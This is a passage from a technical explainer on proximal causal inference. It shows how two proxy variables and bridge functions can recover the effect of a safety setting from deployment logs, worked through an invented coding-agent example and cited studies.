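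There is no record of a new harm, such as the destruction of live databases by a coding agent that has just gained the ability to change them. The analyst then has the same problem that Eckles and Bakshy had with unpopular websites. A long record of related events, such as commands that users cancelled or deletions they undid, may help, as shares from other websites did. But when Eckles and Bakshy used those shares without the closest match, they still overestimated the effect by about 70%.

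Gordon and colleagues found smaller errors for actions that few people would have taken without the ads. If nobody would have bought the product without the ad, every purchase is due to the ad and there is no confounding to remove. This reasoning doesn't carry over to safety measures, even when the harm is rare, because they work by preventing harm that would otherwise have happened, and there is nothing to prevent if no adopter would have come to harm without the measure.

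For parental controls, the logs contain neither a long record of the harm nor the family's reasons for linking accounts, so these comparisons give little reason to trust an adjusted estimate. The confirmation setting for a coding agent remains a better candidate for adjustment.

### Inferring the hidden trait from outcomes

*Observing the unobserved confounding through its effects* (Stoumpou, Bertsimas and colleagues, 2026), a medical study, tries to use patients' outcomes to estimate a hidden factor missing from their records. Its premise is that if two patients have similar records and the same treatment but one relapses much earlier, something unrecorded probably made the difference. The study compares each patient who relapsed with similar patients in the same treatment group who stayed well for longer, and each patient who did not relapse with similar patients who did. The size of the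 difference becomes the patient's score for the hidden factor. The study then weights or matches the patients so that the treated and untreated groups have similar average scores and similar recorded characteristics.

They tested the method on three groups of cancer patients, comparing the hazard ratios with those from randomised trials of the same treatments. Adding the hidden factor brought the estimate closer to the trial result in all nine comparisons. The nine comparisons came from balancing the same three groups of patients in three ways, so they were not independent. If the method were equally likely to help or hurt in each group, it would have a one in eight chance of helping in all three. One group had only 29 treated patients, three of whom relapsed.

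A more basic problem is that the method's score is partly a result of the treatment, like a count of deletions during follow-up, so adjusting for it can hide the treatment's effect. Suppose a company randomly gives a setting to 1,000 of 2,000 users with identical records, and the setting halves data loss from 20% to 10%. Under a version of this method, everyone who lost data scores −1, because similar users in the same group did not, and everyone else scores +1. The average score is 0.8 with the setting and 0.6 without it. Weighting the users until these averages match also makes the loss rates match, so the setting appears to have no effect.

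In survival data the scores also depend on when each patient relapsed, so the effect need not disappear completely. Stoumpou and colleagues checked for distortion by applying the method to data from two randomised trials, where there should be no confounding to correct. The result stayed within about 10% of the trial's hazard ratio in four of six comparisons. But one trial found a hazard ratio of 1.00, meaning no effect, so it could not be used to test whether the method erases real effects. In the other, 16% of treated and 30% of untreated patients relapsed, and adding the hidden factor brought the estimate closer to the trial result with two of the three balancing methods. This is somewhat reassuring, but the trial had only 162 patients.

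Estimates from six groups of hospitals also became more alike after the adjustment. The method may have removed hidden confounding, but shrinking every effect towards zero would also make the estimates more alike. To learn about a hidden trait without this risk, an analyst needs measurements of it that the treatment could not have changed.

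## Proxies: how two imperfect measurements can remove hidden selection

In case 2 of the invented example, the logs do not record who is cautious. But cautious people probably behave differently in other ways too, and the logs may record some of those behaviors, which can serve as proxies for caution. Under certain conditions, two such proxies are enough to recover the effect of the confirmation setting, even though neither reveals who is cautious.

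Suppose the logs contain two proxies for caution from before the company launched the setting. W is whether the user had reset a forgotten password, which 20% of cautious users and 60% of incautious users had done. Z is whether the user had opted in to weekly usage reports, which 70% of cautious users and 30% of incautious users had done. Among equally cautious users, W and Z are unrelated to each other, to uptake and to data loss.

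Everything else in case 2 stays the same. Half of the users are cautious, and 80% of them use the setting, compared with 20% of the others. The setting lowers the risk of data loss from 8% to 4% for cautious users and from 20% to 16% for the others.

### Why adjusting for the proxies directly fails

The obvious approach is to treat W and Z like any other recorded variables and adjust for them as in case 1.

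| Variables adjusted for | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| None | −0.112 |
| Password reset (W) | −0.104 |
| Weekly reports (Z) | −0.104 |
| Both proxies | −0.096 |
| Caution itself, if the logs recorded it | −0.040 |

Using both proxies removes less than a quarter of the bias, because adopters and non-adopters with the same proxy values still differ in caution. Among users who never reset a password, 89% of adopters are cautious, compared with 33% of non-adopters. Among those who did, the shares are 57% and 8%.

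*Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) reviews earlier work on this approach. Greenland suggested in 1980 that adjusting for a yes-or-no proxy generally reduces the bias if the proxy is unrelated to treatment and outcome among people with the same hidden trait. If the trait has more than two levels, even reducing the bias requires further assumptions. Some bias remains after the adjustment in both cases.

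Adding many more proxies would help, since together they would reveal more about each user's caution. This may partly explain why thousands of past behaviours worked so well in Eckles and Bakshy's study of link sharing. With only a few proxies, the analyst has to use them differently.

### From negative controls to proxies

Epidemiologists first used such variables, which they called negative controls, to detect confounding. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) traces the reasoning to Bradford Hill's criterion of specificity from the 1960s, under which a causal claim is more credible if the exposure is associated with the outcome it should affect and not with other outcomes.

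*A Confounding Bridge Approach for Double Negative Control Inference on Causal Effects* (Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2018) describes two examples. After a 1981 earthquake in Athens, deaths from heart disease rose within days. Deaths from cancer, which sudden stress could not have caused so quickly, did not rise, which supported the claim that stress had caused the heart deaths. In rural southern India, children whose water contained more *E. coli* had slightly more diarrhoea. They also had more coughs and congestion, which the bacteria were unlikely to cause, so at least part of the association with diarrhoea was probably confounding.

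Lipsitch and colleagues popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology in 2010. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (2020) found that researchers were still mainly using negative controls to detect bias rather than remove it.

The method for removing hidden selection came from research on measurement error. If an analyst knows how often each kind of user resets a password, they can work out from the logs how many users of each kind there are. In case 2, 28% of adopters had reset a password. Since the rate is 20% for cautious users and 60% for incautious ones, 80% of adopters must be cautious, which is 4,000 people. Of the 320 adopters who lost data, 40% had reset a password, so half of them, or 160, must be cautious. The loss rate among cautious adopters is therefore 160 out of 4,000, or 4%. Greenland and Lash (2008) described a general version of this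 calculation, and *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2012) analysed when such "effect restoration" is possible.

The logs don't contain the rates of 20% and 60%, so the analyst would need another source, such as a survey that measured caution directly. *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference* (Kuroki and Pearl, 2014) gives conditions under which proxies can recover the effect without an external study. Its general method uses two independent proxies to work out the error rates from the data, then applies the earlier calculation.

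Miao and colleagues (*Biometrika*, 2018) proved that the analyst does not need the error rates, because two proxies can determine the effect even when many different error rates would fit the data. Their result also covers cases where W affects the outcome, which Kuroki and Pearl's general method does not allow.

Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues then proposed looking for proxies among the variables that a study already records. They sort these variables into common causes of treatment and outcome (which belong in X), uptake-side proxies (Z), and outcome-side proxies (W). In HIV treatment, for example, doctors use a patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, to decide when to start therapy. The count could serve as Z because it is only an error-prone snapshot of the immune system, whose actual state drives the disease. A score on a test of memory and thinking could serve as W if the hidden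 trait is the patient's underlying cognitive impairment.

### The two conditions on the proxies

The method requires that the proxies meet two conditions:

Y ⊥ Z | A, U, X

W ⊥ (A, Z) | U, X

The condition on Z means that, among users with the same caution, recorded variables and setting, those with weekly reports lose data as often as those without. Z can therefore be related to the outcome only through those three factors. The condition on W means that, among users with the same caution and recorded variables, a past password reset gives no information about uptake or weekly reports.

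*Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions* (Schott, 2026) illustrates the conditions with a study of flu vaccination and hospital stays for respiratory infections. The hidden trait is how health-conscious people are. Z is the number of cancer screenings a person has had, which should not prevent infections. W is whether the person has had a traumatic injury, which neither a flu vaccine nor a cancer screening should affect. Health-conscious people presumably have more screenings and fewer injuries, so both variables reflect the trait.

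The conditions allow Z to influence uptake, as it would if the weekly reports advertised the new setting. They also allow W to influence the outcome, as it would if resetting a password sometimes disconnected a user's backups. But any cause that W and Z share must be included in U or X. For example, if people with older accounts have had more time both to forget a password and to discover the weekly reports, X must include account age.

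The analyst cannot test either condition with the logs, because both involve U, which the logs do not record. Timing helps with part of the condition on W, since the setting cannot have caused a password reset that happened before the setting existed. The analyst has to argue for the rest from knowledge of the product and its users, and it is hard to find log fields for which that argument is convincing.

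The method also keeps most of the assumptions behind ordinary adjustment. *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* (2026) lists them: the treatment must be well defined, one person's treatment must not affect another's outcome, and there must be overlap. Overlap now means that every kind of user, at every level of the hidden trait, has some chance of having the safety setting on and some chance of having it off. The analyst must still assume that no confounding remains among users with the same U and X. This is much easier to accept than assuming the same for X alone, because U can stand for whatever the logs leave out, but a broader U is harder for the proxies to capture.

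### The linear case

The method is easiest to follow when the hidden trait has a constant effect on both the outcome and W. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues start from two equations:

E(Y | A, Z, X, U) = β₀ + βₐA + βᵤU + βₓX

E(W | A, Z, X, U) = η₀ + ηᵤU + ηₓX

The effect of the measure is βₐ. Because of the two conditions on the proxies, Z does not appear on the right side of either equation, and A does not appear on the right side of the equation for W. W must also reflect the trait, so ηᵤ cannot be zero.

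The analyst cannot use these equations directly because they contain U. The derivation removes it in three steps.

1. Average both equations over users with the same A, Z and X. This replaces U with E(U | A, Z, X), the average level of the trait among those users.
2. Rearrange the averaged equation for W to get E(U | A, Z, X) = {E(W | A, Z, X) − η₀ − ηₓX} / ηᵤ.
3. Substitute this into the averaged equation for Y.

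The result is

E(Y | A, Z, X) = β₀* + βₐA + (βᵤ/ηᵤ) E(W | A, Z, X) + βₓ*X,

where β₀* and βₓ* are new constants. Everything in this equation except the constants comes from recorded data, and the coefficient on A is still the effect. The analyst can therefore predict W from A, Z and X with one regression, then regress Y on A, X and the predicted value of W.

Case 2 has this form. If U = 1 for cautious users and 0 for others, the risk of losing data is 0.20 − 0.04A − 0.12U and the chance of a password reset is 0.60 − 0.40U. The ratio βᵤ/ηᵤ is −0.12/−0.40 = 0.3, so the final equation is

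E(Y | A, Z) = 0.02 − 0.04A + 0.3 E(W | A, Z).

The predicted value of W works where W itself fails because it averages out the chance in who forgets a password. One user's reset is only weak evidence of that user's caution. But if 24% of one large group and 35% of another have reset a password, the difference precisely measures how much the groups differ in caution, up to the unknown factor ηᵤ.

Z is necessary because it divides users with the same setting into groups that differ in caution. Without Z, the analyst knows only that 28% of adopters and 52% of non-adopters had reset a password, and that 6.4% of adopters and 17.6% of non-adopters lost data. These figures also fit the world described earlier, in which the setting does nothing and caution accounts for the entire difference in data loss, if 25% of cautious and 55% of incautious users in that world have reset a password.

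We can use Z to tell the two worlds apart. In the world where the setting does nothing, caution lowers the risk of loss by 14 percentage points and the reset rate by 30 points. So among users with the same setting, any difference in losses between those with and without weekly reports would be 14/30, or 0.47, times the difference in resets. The ratio in the logs is 0.3, which rules this world out.

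Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen give a simple model with normally distributed variables in which the treatment, the outcome and an outcome-side proxy W are not enough to determine whether the effect is positive or negative. This is true even if the analyst knows the form of every equation and the distribution of the hidden trait. Methods that use a single proxy therefore need other assumptions to replace Z.

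### The bridge function

The general method doesn't require straight-line relationships. Instead of a ratio, the analyst looks for a bridge function, h(a, x, w), which satisfies

E(Y | a, z, x) = E[h(a, x, W) | a, z, x]

for every value of z. The left side is the loss rate among users with setting a, uptake-side proxy z and recorded variables x. The right side is the average of h over the password histories of the same users. Both involve only recorded data.

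Once the analyst has found h, the mean potential outcome is

E[Y(a)] = E[h(a, X, W)],

which is the average of h over all users, whatever setting they actually have. The average effect is the result for a = 1 minus the result for a = 0.

Schott gives a line-by-line proof, adapted from earlier work. For average outcomes, it has four steps.

1. The loss rate in a group with the same a, z and x is the average of E(Y | a, u, x) over the levels u of the hidden trait in that group. Z does not appear in E(Y | a, u, x) because of the condition on Z.
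2. The average of h in the same group is the average of E[h(a, x, W) | u, x] over the same levels. By the condition on W, neither a nor z affects how W is distributed among users with the same u and x.
3. The bridge equation makes these two averages equal for every z. If the groups with different values of z differ enough in their mix of hidden traits, this is possible only if the quantities are equal at each level of the trait: E(Y | a, u, x) = E[h(a, x, W) | u, x].
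4. Averaging the left side of this equality over the traits of all users gives E[Y(a)], because no confounding remains given U and X. Averaging the right side gives E[h(a, X, W)].

The analyst never learns any user's trait, or even how common the trait is. The bridge function only has to give the right average for each kind of user. Several functions may satisfy the bridge equation, especially if W has more categories than the hidden trait, but under these conditions they all give the same mean.

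Ordinary adjustment is the special case where X and W together remove all confounding. The analyst then doesn't need Z and can use h(a, x, w) = E(Y | a, x, w), the loss rate among users with those recorded values. Averaging it over all users gives the same weighted average as in case 1. With a = 0, this bridge function is the users' risk without the measure, which makes it a prognostic score.

### Solving case 2

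Case 2 has no relevant X, so the analyst needs only the following counts.

| Setting | Weekly reports | Users | Lost data | Had reset a password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Yes | 3,100 | 160 (5.16%) | 740 (23.87%) |
| On | No | 1,900 | 160 (8.42%) | 660 (34.74%) |
| Off | Yes | 1,900 | 296 (15.58%) | 860 (45.26%) |
| Off | No | 3,100 | 584 (18.84%) | 1,740 (56.13%) |

When both proxies are yes-or-no variables, the bridge equation is a pair of linear equations for each setting, one for users with weekly reports and one for users without. The analyst solves each pair and then averages the solution over W, as *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) explains.

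The slope of the bridge is

g(a) = {E(Y | a, Z = 1) − E(Y | a, Z = 0)} / {P(W = 1 | a, Z = 1) − P(W = 1 | a, Z = 0)}.

For adopters the slope is (5.16 − 8.42) / (23.87 − 34.74) = 0.3, and for non-adopters it is (15.58 − 18.84) / (45.26 − 56.13) = 0.3. The slopes are equal here because caution lowers the risk by 12 percentage points with or without the setting, but they can differ in other cases.

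The bridge itself is

h(a, w) = E(Y | a, z) + g(a)[w − P(W = 1 | a, z)],

and either value of z gives the same result. Using the users with weekly reports,

h(1, w) = 0.0516 + 0.3(w − 0.2387) = −0.02 + 0.3w

h(0, w) = 0.1558 + 0.3(w − 0.4526) = 0.02 + 0.3w.

Of all 10,000 users, 40% had reset a password. The mean outcomes are therefore −0.02 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.10 with the setting and 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.14 without it. The estimated effect is 0.10 − 0.14 = −0.040, which is correct.

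The formula for h in the 2020 preprint by Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues wrongly has a minus sign in front of g(a). With that sign, z no longer cancels, and the bridge for adopters would be 0.123 − 0.3w when calculated from users with weekly reports but 0.188 − 0.3w when calculated from users without them. The formula for the mean repeats the sign and also uses the rate of W within each setting group instead of the rate among all users. Even with the correct sign, using the adopters' own reset rate of 28% would only give back their raw loss rate of 6.4%.

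The bridge is −0.02 for an adopter who never reset a password. It can be negative because it only has to average to the right risk for each kind of user; it is not an individual's probability of losing data. Among cautious users, 80% have a bridge value of −0.02 with the setting and 20% have 0.28, which averages to 0.04. Among incautious users, 40% have −0.02 and 60% have 0.28, which averages to 0.16.

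The bridge differs greatly from the rates that ordinary adjustment uses. Among non-adopters, 19.1% of those who had reset a password lost data, compared with 16.0% of those who had not, a difference of about three percentage points. The bridge widens this difference to 30 points to compensate for how poorly password resets measure caution.

Among adopters, the group with a reset rate of 23.9% has a loss rate of 5.2%, and the group with a reset rate of 34.7% has a loss rate of 8.4%. Extending a straight line through these two points to 40%, the reset rate of the whole user base, gives a loss rate of 10%. This is the loss rate if everybody had the setting on. For non-adopters, the analyst extends the line from reset rates of 56.1% and 45.3% down to 40% and gets 14%, the loss rate if everybody had the setting off.

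Miao and colleagues write the same result as a weighted average of the loss rates at the two values of Z. Ordinary adjustment for Z would give each adopter group a weight of 0.5, because half of all users get weekly reports. The proxy method gives a weight of 1.48 to adopters without reports and −0.48 to adopters with them. One weight is negative whenever the line extends beyond the two groups, and small errors in their rates then become larger errors in the result.

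Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen give another version, for a bridge with the same slope in both groups:

effect = (difference in Y given Z) − g × (difference in W given Z),

where both differences are between adopters and non-adopters. Among users with the same choice about weekly reports, adopters lost data 10.4 percentage points less often than non-adopters and had reset a password 21.4 points less often. The setting cannot have caused the difference in resets, so this difference comes from caution. Multiplying it by 0.3 converts it into the difference in losses that caution would produce, which is 6.4 points. The remaining four points are the effect of the setting.

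Vlassis, Hebda and colleagues (2020), in *On Proximal Causal Learning with Many Hidden Confounders*, tested the method on simulated data. Their motivating example is whether using part of an online service's interface leads people to buy something. Price-consciousness, which the service doesn't record, could affect both use and purchases. In their basic simulation, with yes-or-no variables and 100 runs, a regression that included both proxies was wrong by 24% of the true effect on average, compared with 0.1% for the proxy method.

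These simulated data satisfied the conditions on the proxies, as case 2 does, but the error can be large when the conditions fail. If the weekly reports themselves lower the risk of data loss by one percentage point, perhaps because they remind people to check their files, the slope g rises to 0.39 and the estimated effect of the setting shrinks from −0.040 to −0.020. If the reports lower the risk by two points, the setting appears to have almost no effect. In *Negative controls*, Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) studied such violations in another example with yes-or-no variables and found that the proxy method was sometimes considerably more biased than the raw comparison.

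### Completeness

The proof depends on groups with different values of Z having sufficiently different mixes of hidden traits. The formal version of this requirement is completeness. For every a and x, it must be true that

if E[v(U) | a, z, x] = 0 for all z, then v(U) = 0,

whatever the function v. In the proof, v(u) is the bridge's error for users with trait u, meaning their true risk minus the average of h. The bridge equation guarantees only that these errors average to zero at each value of z. Completeness ensures that they are not cancelling each other out.

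In case 2, 90.3% of adopters with weekly reports are cautious, compared with 63.2% of adopters without them. If v₁ is the error for cautious users and v₀ the error for incautious users, the bridge equation implies that

0.903v₁ + 0.097v₀ = 0

0.632v₁ + 0.368v₀ = 0,

and the only solution is v₁ = v₀ = 0. If opting in to reports had nothing to do with caution, 80% of adopters would be cautious in both groups. The two equations would then be identical, and errors such as v₁ = 0.01 and v₀ = −0.04 would satisfy them.

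A yes-or-no Z also could never satisfy completeness if there were three kinds of user, because two equations cannot determine three errors. In general, when all the variables are categories, Z needs at least as many categories as U. W needs at least as many too, so that a bridge function exists however the trait affects the outcome. An analyst can create more categories by combining several proxies, but each additional proxy must also meet the conditions.

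Completeness can fail even when a proxy has enough categories. Suppose there are three kinds of user, and Z records whether people get daily reports, weekly reports or none. If two kinds choose among these options with the same probabilities and are equally likely to turn on the setting, we cannot use Z to tell them apart.

*ProximalFM* (2026) suggests how common this problem might be. In all of its simulated datasets, the proxies had enough categories or dimensions for the hidden trait, which usually had several components. The researchers measured the additional share of each component's variation that each proxy predicted. Averaged over the components, this share was about 0.28 in the median dataset. For the hardest component to predict, it was only about 0.05, and roughly 60% of datasets fell below the paper's threshold of 0.1 for a weak proxy. A share of 0.05 need not violate completeness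 in the strict sense, but the data would contain very little information about that component.

Analysts can partly check the requirement. Miao and colleagues show that if W, Z and U have the same number of categories, completeness holds when the matrix of probabilities P(W | Z, a, x), which involves only recorded variables, is invertible. For yes-or-no proxies, this means W and Z must be associated among users with the same setting and X. They are in case 2, where people with weekly reports have lower reset rates in both groups. However, this check assumes there are only two kinds of user, and the association could remain even if there were a third.

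Real caution presumably varies by degrees and has many causes. People might be cautious because of their temperament, their employer's rules or an earlier accident, and such causes can combine in thousands of ways. Vlassis and colleagues point out that the causes can far outnumber the proxies' categories if they all act through a simpler trait. For example, two yes-or-no proxies are enough if the causes influence uptake only by making a person cautious or incautious, and the proxies and data losses depend only on which of the two the person is. If the trait varies continuously instead, completeness generally requires proxies that also vary continuously, such as the number of days since the last password reset.

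### Replacing completeness with a second bridge

Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference Under Unmeasured Confounding With Negative Controls*, avoid completeness by using a second bridge function. The bridge h uses W to reproduce the hidden trait's influence on the outcome. The second bridge, q(a, x, z), uses Z to reproduce the trait's influence on uptake:

E[q(a, x, Z) | A = a, U, X] = 1 / P(A = a | U, X).

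The right side is a weight. If only one in five incautious users turns the setting on, each incautious adopter has to represent five incautious users. The logs don't record who is incautious, so q assigns weights based on Z that average 5 among incautious adopters and 1.25 among cautious ones.

To find q in case 2, the analyst chooses weights for adopters so that the weighted adopters match the whole user base in how many had reset a password and how many had not. Let q₁ be the weight for adopters with weekly reports and q₀ the weight for those without. Then

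740q₁ + 660q₀ = 4,000

2,360q₁ + 1,240q₀ = 6,000.

The solution is q₁ = −1.5625 and q₀ = 7.8125. Each adopter group contains 160 people who lost data, so the weighted number of losses is 160 × (−1.5625) + 160 × 7.8125 = 1,000. This is 10% of all users, the same result as with h.

Kallus and colleagues prove that the analyst does not need completeness if some function h reproduces the outcome risk at every level of the hidden trait and the equations for q in the recorded data have a solution. Any h that satisfies the bridge equation in the logs then gives the correct mean, even if it is wrong for particular kinds of user.

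To see why, let d be the difference between the h the analyst found and one that is right for every kind of user. Both satisfy the bridge equation, so among adopters d averages to zero at each value of z. Weighting adopters by q gives them the same distribution of W as the whole user base, so the average of d over all users equals its weighted average among adopters. Since q depends only on z (and x), this weighted average combines averages that are all zero, so the error in the mean is zero. The same argument applies to non-adopters.

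The existence of h alone is not enough. If Z were a coin toss, the correct bridge would still satisfy the equation in the logs, but so would a bridge that gave every adopter 0.064 and every non-adopter 0.176, which reproduces the raw gap. The equations for q would have no solution in this case, because weighting adopters by a coin toss cannot change the share of them who had reset a password.

Completeness requires the proxies to capture all variation in the hidden trait, whereas Kallus and colleagues require them to capture only the variation that matters for the outcome and uptake. This requirement can be strictly weaker when the variables have a limited number of categories.

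Suppose case 2 also has a third kind of user, halfway between the other two. Of these users, 40% have reset a password, 14% lose data without the setting and 10% lose data with it. Completeness now fails, because Z has only two values for three kinds of user. But the bridges found earlier still give the right risks for the third kind, 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.14 and −0.02 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.10. If W and Z are associated within each setting group, the equations for q also have a solution, so the same calculation gives the correct effect.

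The method would lose this guarantee if the third kind of user still had a reset rate of 40% but lost data 20% of the time without the setting, as often as the incautious do. A function of a yes-or-no W takes only two values, so its average must change in a straight line with the reset rate. No straight line passes through risks of 8%, 20% and 20% at reset rates of 20%, 40% and 60%. The analyst could still solve the equations and get an answer, and might not be able to tell from the counts in the logs that anything was wrong.

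## Finding valid proxies in deployment logs

In case 2, weekly reports and password resets are valid proxies by assumption. With real logs, the analyst has to choose the fields and justify each one. *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data* (Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith, 2024) describes the difficulty of finding two suitable fields as the main criticism of the proxy method.

One example involves stroke patients who receive one of two kinds of drug for blood clots. The hidden trait is atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and the records include shortness of breath and heart palpitations. Shortness of breath may influence which drug the doctor chooses, so it can't serve as W. A lack of oxygen may also slow the healing of the clot, so shortness of breath can't serve as Z either. Because palpitations can come with shortness of breath, the two symptoms may be correlated even among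 patients with the same atrial fibrillation status.

### A procedure for sorting the fields

For deployment logs, sorting the recorded variables into X, Z and W, as Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues propose, could take five steps.

1. Name the hidden trait precisely enough to say which behaviour would reveal it. For the confirmation setting, caution might mean the habit of checking what the agent is about to do and keeping copies of files.
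2. List fields from before uptake that the trait probably influences. A preference for dark mode probably has nothing to do with caution, so it is useless as a proxy.
3. Ask of each field whether it affects uptake, whether it affects the outcome, and whether the measure could have affected it. Discard any field that the measure could have affected.
4. Assign the remaining fields using the table below.
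5. For each pair of Z and W, ask whether one affects the other and what else could cause both. Add any shared causes to X, or choose a different pair.

| | Does not affect the outcome | Affects the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not affect uptake** | Z or W | W |
| **Affects uptake** | Z | X |

The next table applies these steps to eight fields that a coding agent's logs might contain.

| Field, from before uptake | Tentative role | Most likely problem |
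|---|---|---|
| Opt-in to weekly reports | Z | The reports remind people to check their files, which prevents losses |
| Reading of release notes | Z | The notes warn about bugs that destroy files |
| Password resets | W | The reset page advertises other safety settings, including this one |
| Support tickets | W | Support staff recommend the setting |
| Past data losses | W, doubtful | A loss prompts the user to turn the setting on |
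| Automatic backups | X | They resemble a Z but prevent losses themselves |
| Account age | X | It affects many other fields, so leaving it out links Z to W |
| Time of use | X | People who run jobs overnight leave the setting off and lose more files |

Only five of the eight fields are candidates for Z or W, and there is a plausible objection to each of the five. The analyst can sometimes answer an objection by looking at the product. For instance, if the password reset page has never mentioned the confirmation setting, a reset is unlikely to have led anyone to it.

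Valid proxies are harder to find for parental controls, because the logs mostly record what the teenager does, and a parent who notices late-night use or a worrying conversation may link the accounts in response. Such behavior affects uptake and probably also reflects or affects later harm, so the fields that record it belong in X. The best candidates for W are signs of trouble that parents cannot see, but the logs rarely record what a parent has seen.

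### Past incidents

An earlier measurement of the outcome seems ideal as W, because it reflects the same risks and the safety measure cannot have affected it. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (Yu, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) notes that researchers often use one. For example, a study of flu vaccination in older people used influenza hospitalizations before the flu season.

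Suppose 8% of cautious users and 20% of incautious users in case 2 lost data in the month before launch. If uptake depends only on caution, then 10.4% of future adopters and 17.6% of future non-adopters lost data in that month. This gap of 7.2 points equals the selection bias, so subtracting it from the raw gap of 11.2 points leaves the true effect of 4 points. This calculation is called difference-in-differences.

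But losing files is an obvious reason to turn on a setting that prevents it. Suppose a past loss raises the chance of uptake by ten points, from 80% to 90% for cautious users and from 20% to 30% for incautious ones. The past loss rates are then 12.8% for adopters and 15.2% for non-adopters, so the two groups look about equally careful, although 79% of adopters and only 20% of non-adopters are cautious. With past losses as W and weekly reports as Z, the proxy method gives −0.092 instead of −0.040.

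Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues accept a past outcome as W only if it has no direct effect on the treatment or on Z. That condition is more plausible when users don't notice the harm, for example when only the company's classifier detected a leaked password. If users do notice the harm, past incidents belong in X and the analyst needs a different W.

### Two violations in case 2

Suppose the analyst mistakes automatic backups for a valid Z and uses them instead of weekly reports. As with the reports, 70% of cautious users and 30% of incautious users have them. Backups also lower the risk of data loss by one percentage point.

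| Setting | Backups | Lost data | Had reset a password |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Yes | 4.16% | 23.87% |
| On | No | 8.42% | 34.74% |
| Off | Yes | 14.58% | 45.26% |
| Off | No | 18.84% | 56.13% |

The error is the same as when the weekly reports themselves prevented losses. The slope rises to 0.39, and the estimate shrinks from −0.040 to −0.020 because the analyst attributes 8.4 points of the difference in losses to caution, when the correct figure is 6.4.

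A one-point violation causes a two-point error because the difference in resets between adopters and non-adopters (21.4 points) is about twice the difference between users with and without backups (10.9 points). If backups reflected caution less strongly, the second difference would be smaller and the error larger.

Suppose that Z is valid but the analyst counts password resets in the month after uptake. The page where people turn on the setting also suggests a password manager, so adopting the setting lowers the reset rate by five points. The slope remains 0.30, because the reset rate falls equally for adopters with and without weekly reports. But the difference in resets between adopters and non-adopters grows from 21.4 to 26.4 points. The analyst therefore attributes 0.30 × 26.4 = 7.9 points to caution, and the estimate is −0.025.

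Huang and McCartan (2025), in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference*, derive a general formula for the errors that invalid proxies cause in a linear model. An invalid Z adds an error proportional to its direct effect on the outcome. A W that affects uptake or Z adds an error proportional to the hidden trait's effect on the outcome. A flawed W is therefore most harmful when hidden confounding is severe, which is when an analyst most needs proxies.

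They also apply three methods to data on secret-police surveillance and protest in communist Poland. Z is the number of local priests who secretly cooperated with the police, and W is whether Russia had once occupied the area. For a one-standard-deviation increase in surveillance, the estimated reduction in individual protest was 0.30 standard deviations with ordinary adjustment and 0.63 with the proxy method. It was 0.81 with the third method, which assumes that the number of cooperating priests is unrelated to any hidden trait.

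After adjustment, past occupation correlated ten times as strongly with individual protest as with surveillance, which supports its use as W. But Russian policy had weakened Polish communities, and this may have affected which priests the Church sent there and how easily the police recruited them. In that case, W and Z would be linked and the proxy estimate would be biased. Choosing between the three estimates requires knowledge of Polish history that isn't in the dataset.

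### More than one hidden trait

Caution is probably not the only hidden trait. Skilled users may find confirmation prompts unnecessary and also make fewer mistakes. Heavy users may find the prompts tiresome and also have more opportunities to lose files. If caution, skill and amount of use each have two levels, there are eight kinds of user, and Z and W each need at least eight categories unless the traits act through a variable with fewer levels. The analyst could combine three yes-or-no fields to form Z and another three to form W, but would have to justify six fields as proxies instead of two.

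In *Bias Formulas for Violations of Proximal Identification Assumptions*, Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues (2022) calculate the bias in linear models with two hidden traits but only one Z and one W. In one scenario, the second trait influences both proxies but not uptake or the outcome. In case 2, this trait could be account age. Suppose half of cautious users and half of incautious users have old accounts. Users with old accounts are 20 percentage points more likely than those with new accounts to get weekly reports, and also 20 points more likely to have reset a password. The average rates for cautious users and for incautious users stay as they were.

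Cautious users are more likely to get reports and less likely to reset passwords, while users with old accounts are more likely to do both. These tendencies partly cancel, so the difference in resets between adopters with and without reports shrinks from 10.9 to 6.6 points. The slope rises to 0.49 and the estimate becomes +0.006, which makes a protective setting look slightly harmful. If account age changed each proxy by more than about 23 points, the proxy estimate would be further from the truth than the raw gap. Including account age in X removes the error, but the analyst can do this only if they think of it and the logs record it.

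Cobzaru and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large when the two traits link the proxies in opposite directions, as they do here. If both traits link them in the same direction and the treatment has the same effect on everyone, the proxy estimate is always less biased than the raw gap.

In their other scenario, the second trait affects uptake and the outcome, but neither proxy reflects it. If skilled users leave the setting off and lose fewer files, skill makes adopters look worse while caution makes them look better, so the two biases partly cancel in the raw gap. Adjusting with proxies that reflect only caution removes the caution bias but leaves the skill bias, which can make the estimate less accurate. Cobzaru and colleagues think analysts will find it hard to rule out either problem from knowledge of the subject.

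### Deriving proxies from text

When no recorded field is suitable, Chen and colleagues propose deriving both proxies from text. For each person, the analyst selects two separate pieces of text from before the treatment. One language model predicts from one piece whether the person has the hidden trait, and its output becomes Z. A different model does the same with the other piece, and its output becomes W. Both models work zero-shot, meaning without training examples of people who have the trait. The analyst then uses the two outputs like any other pair of proxies.

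Each part of this design avoids a specific error:

- Treating one model's answer as the trait itself leaves confounding wherever the model is wrong.
- Text from after the treatment may reflect the treatment or the outcome.
- If both answers come from the same text, a misleading phrase can affect both, which links W and Z.
- Using one model for both pieces is valid in theory, but gave more biased results on real medical notes. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model was relying on what it had learned in training and giving similar answers whatever the notes contained.

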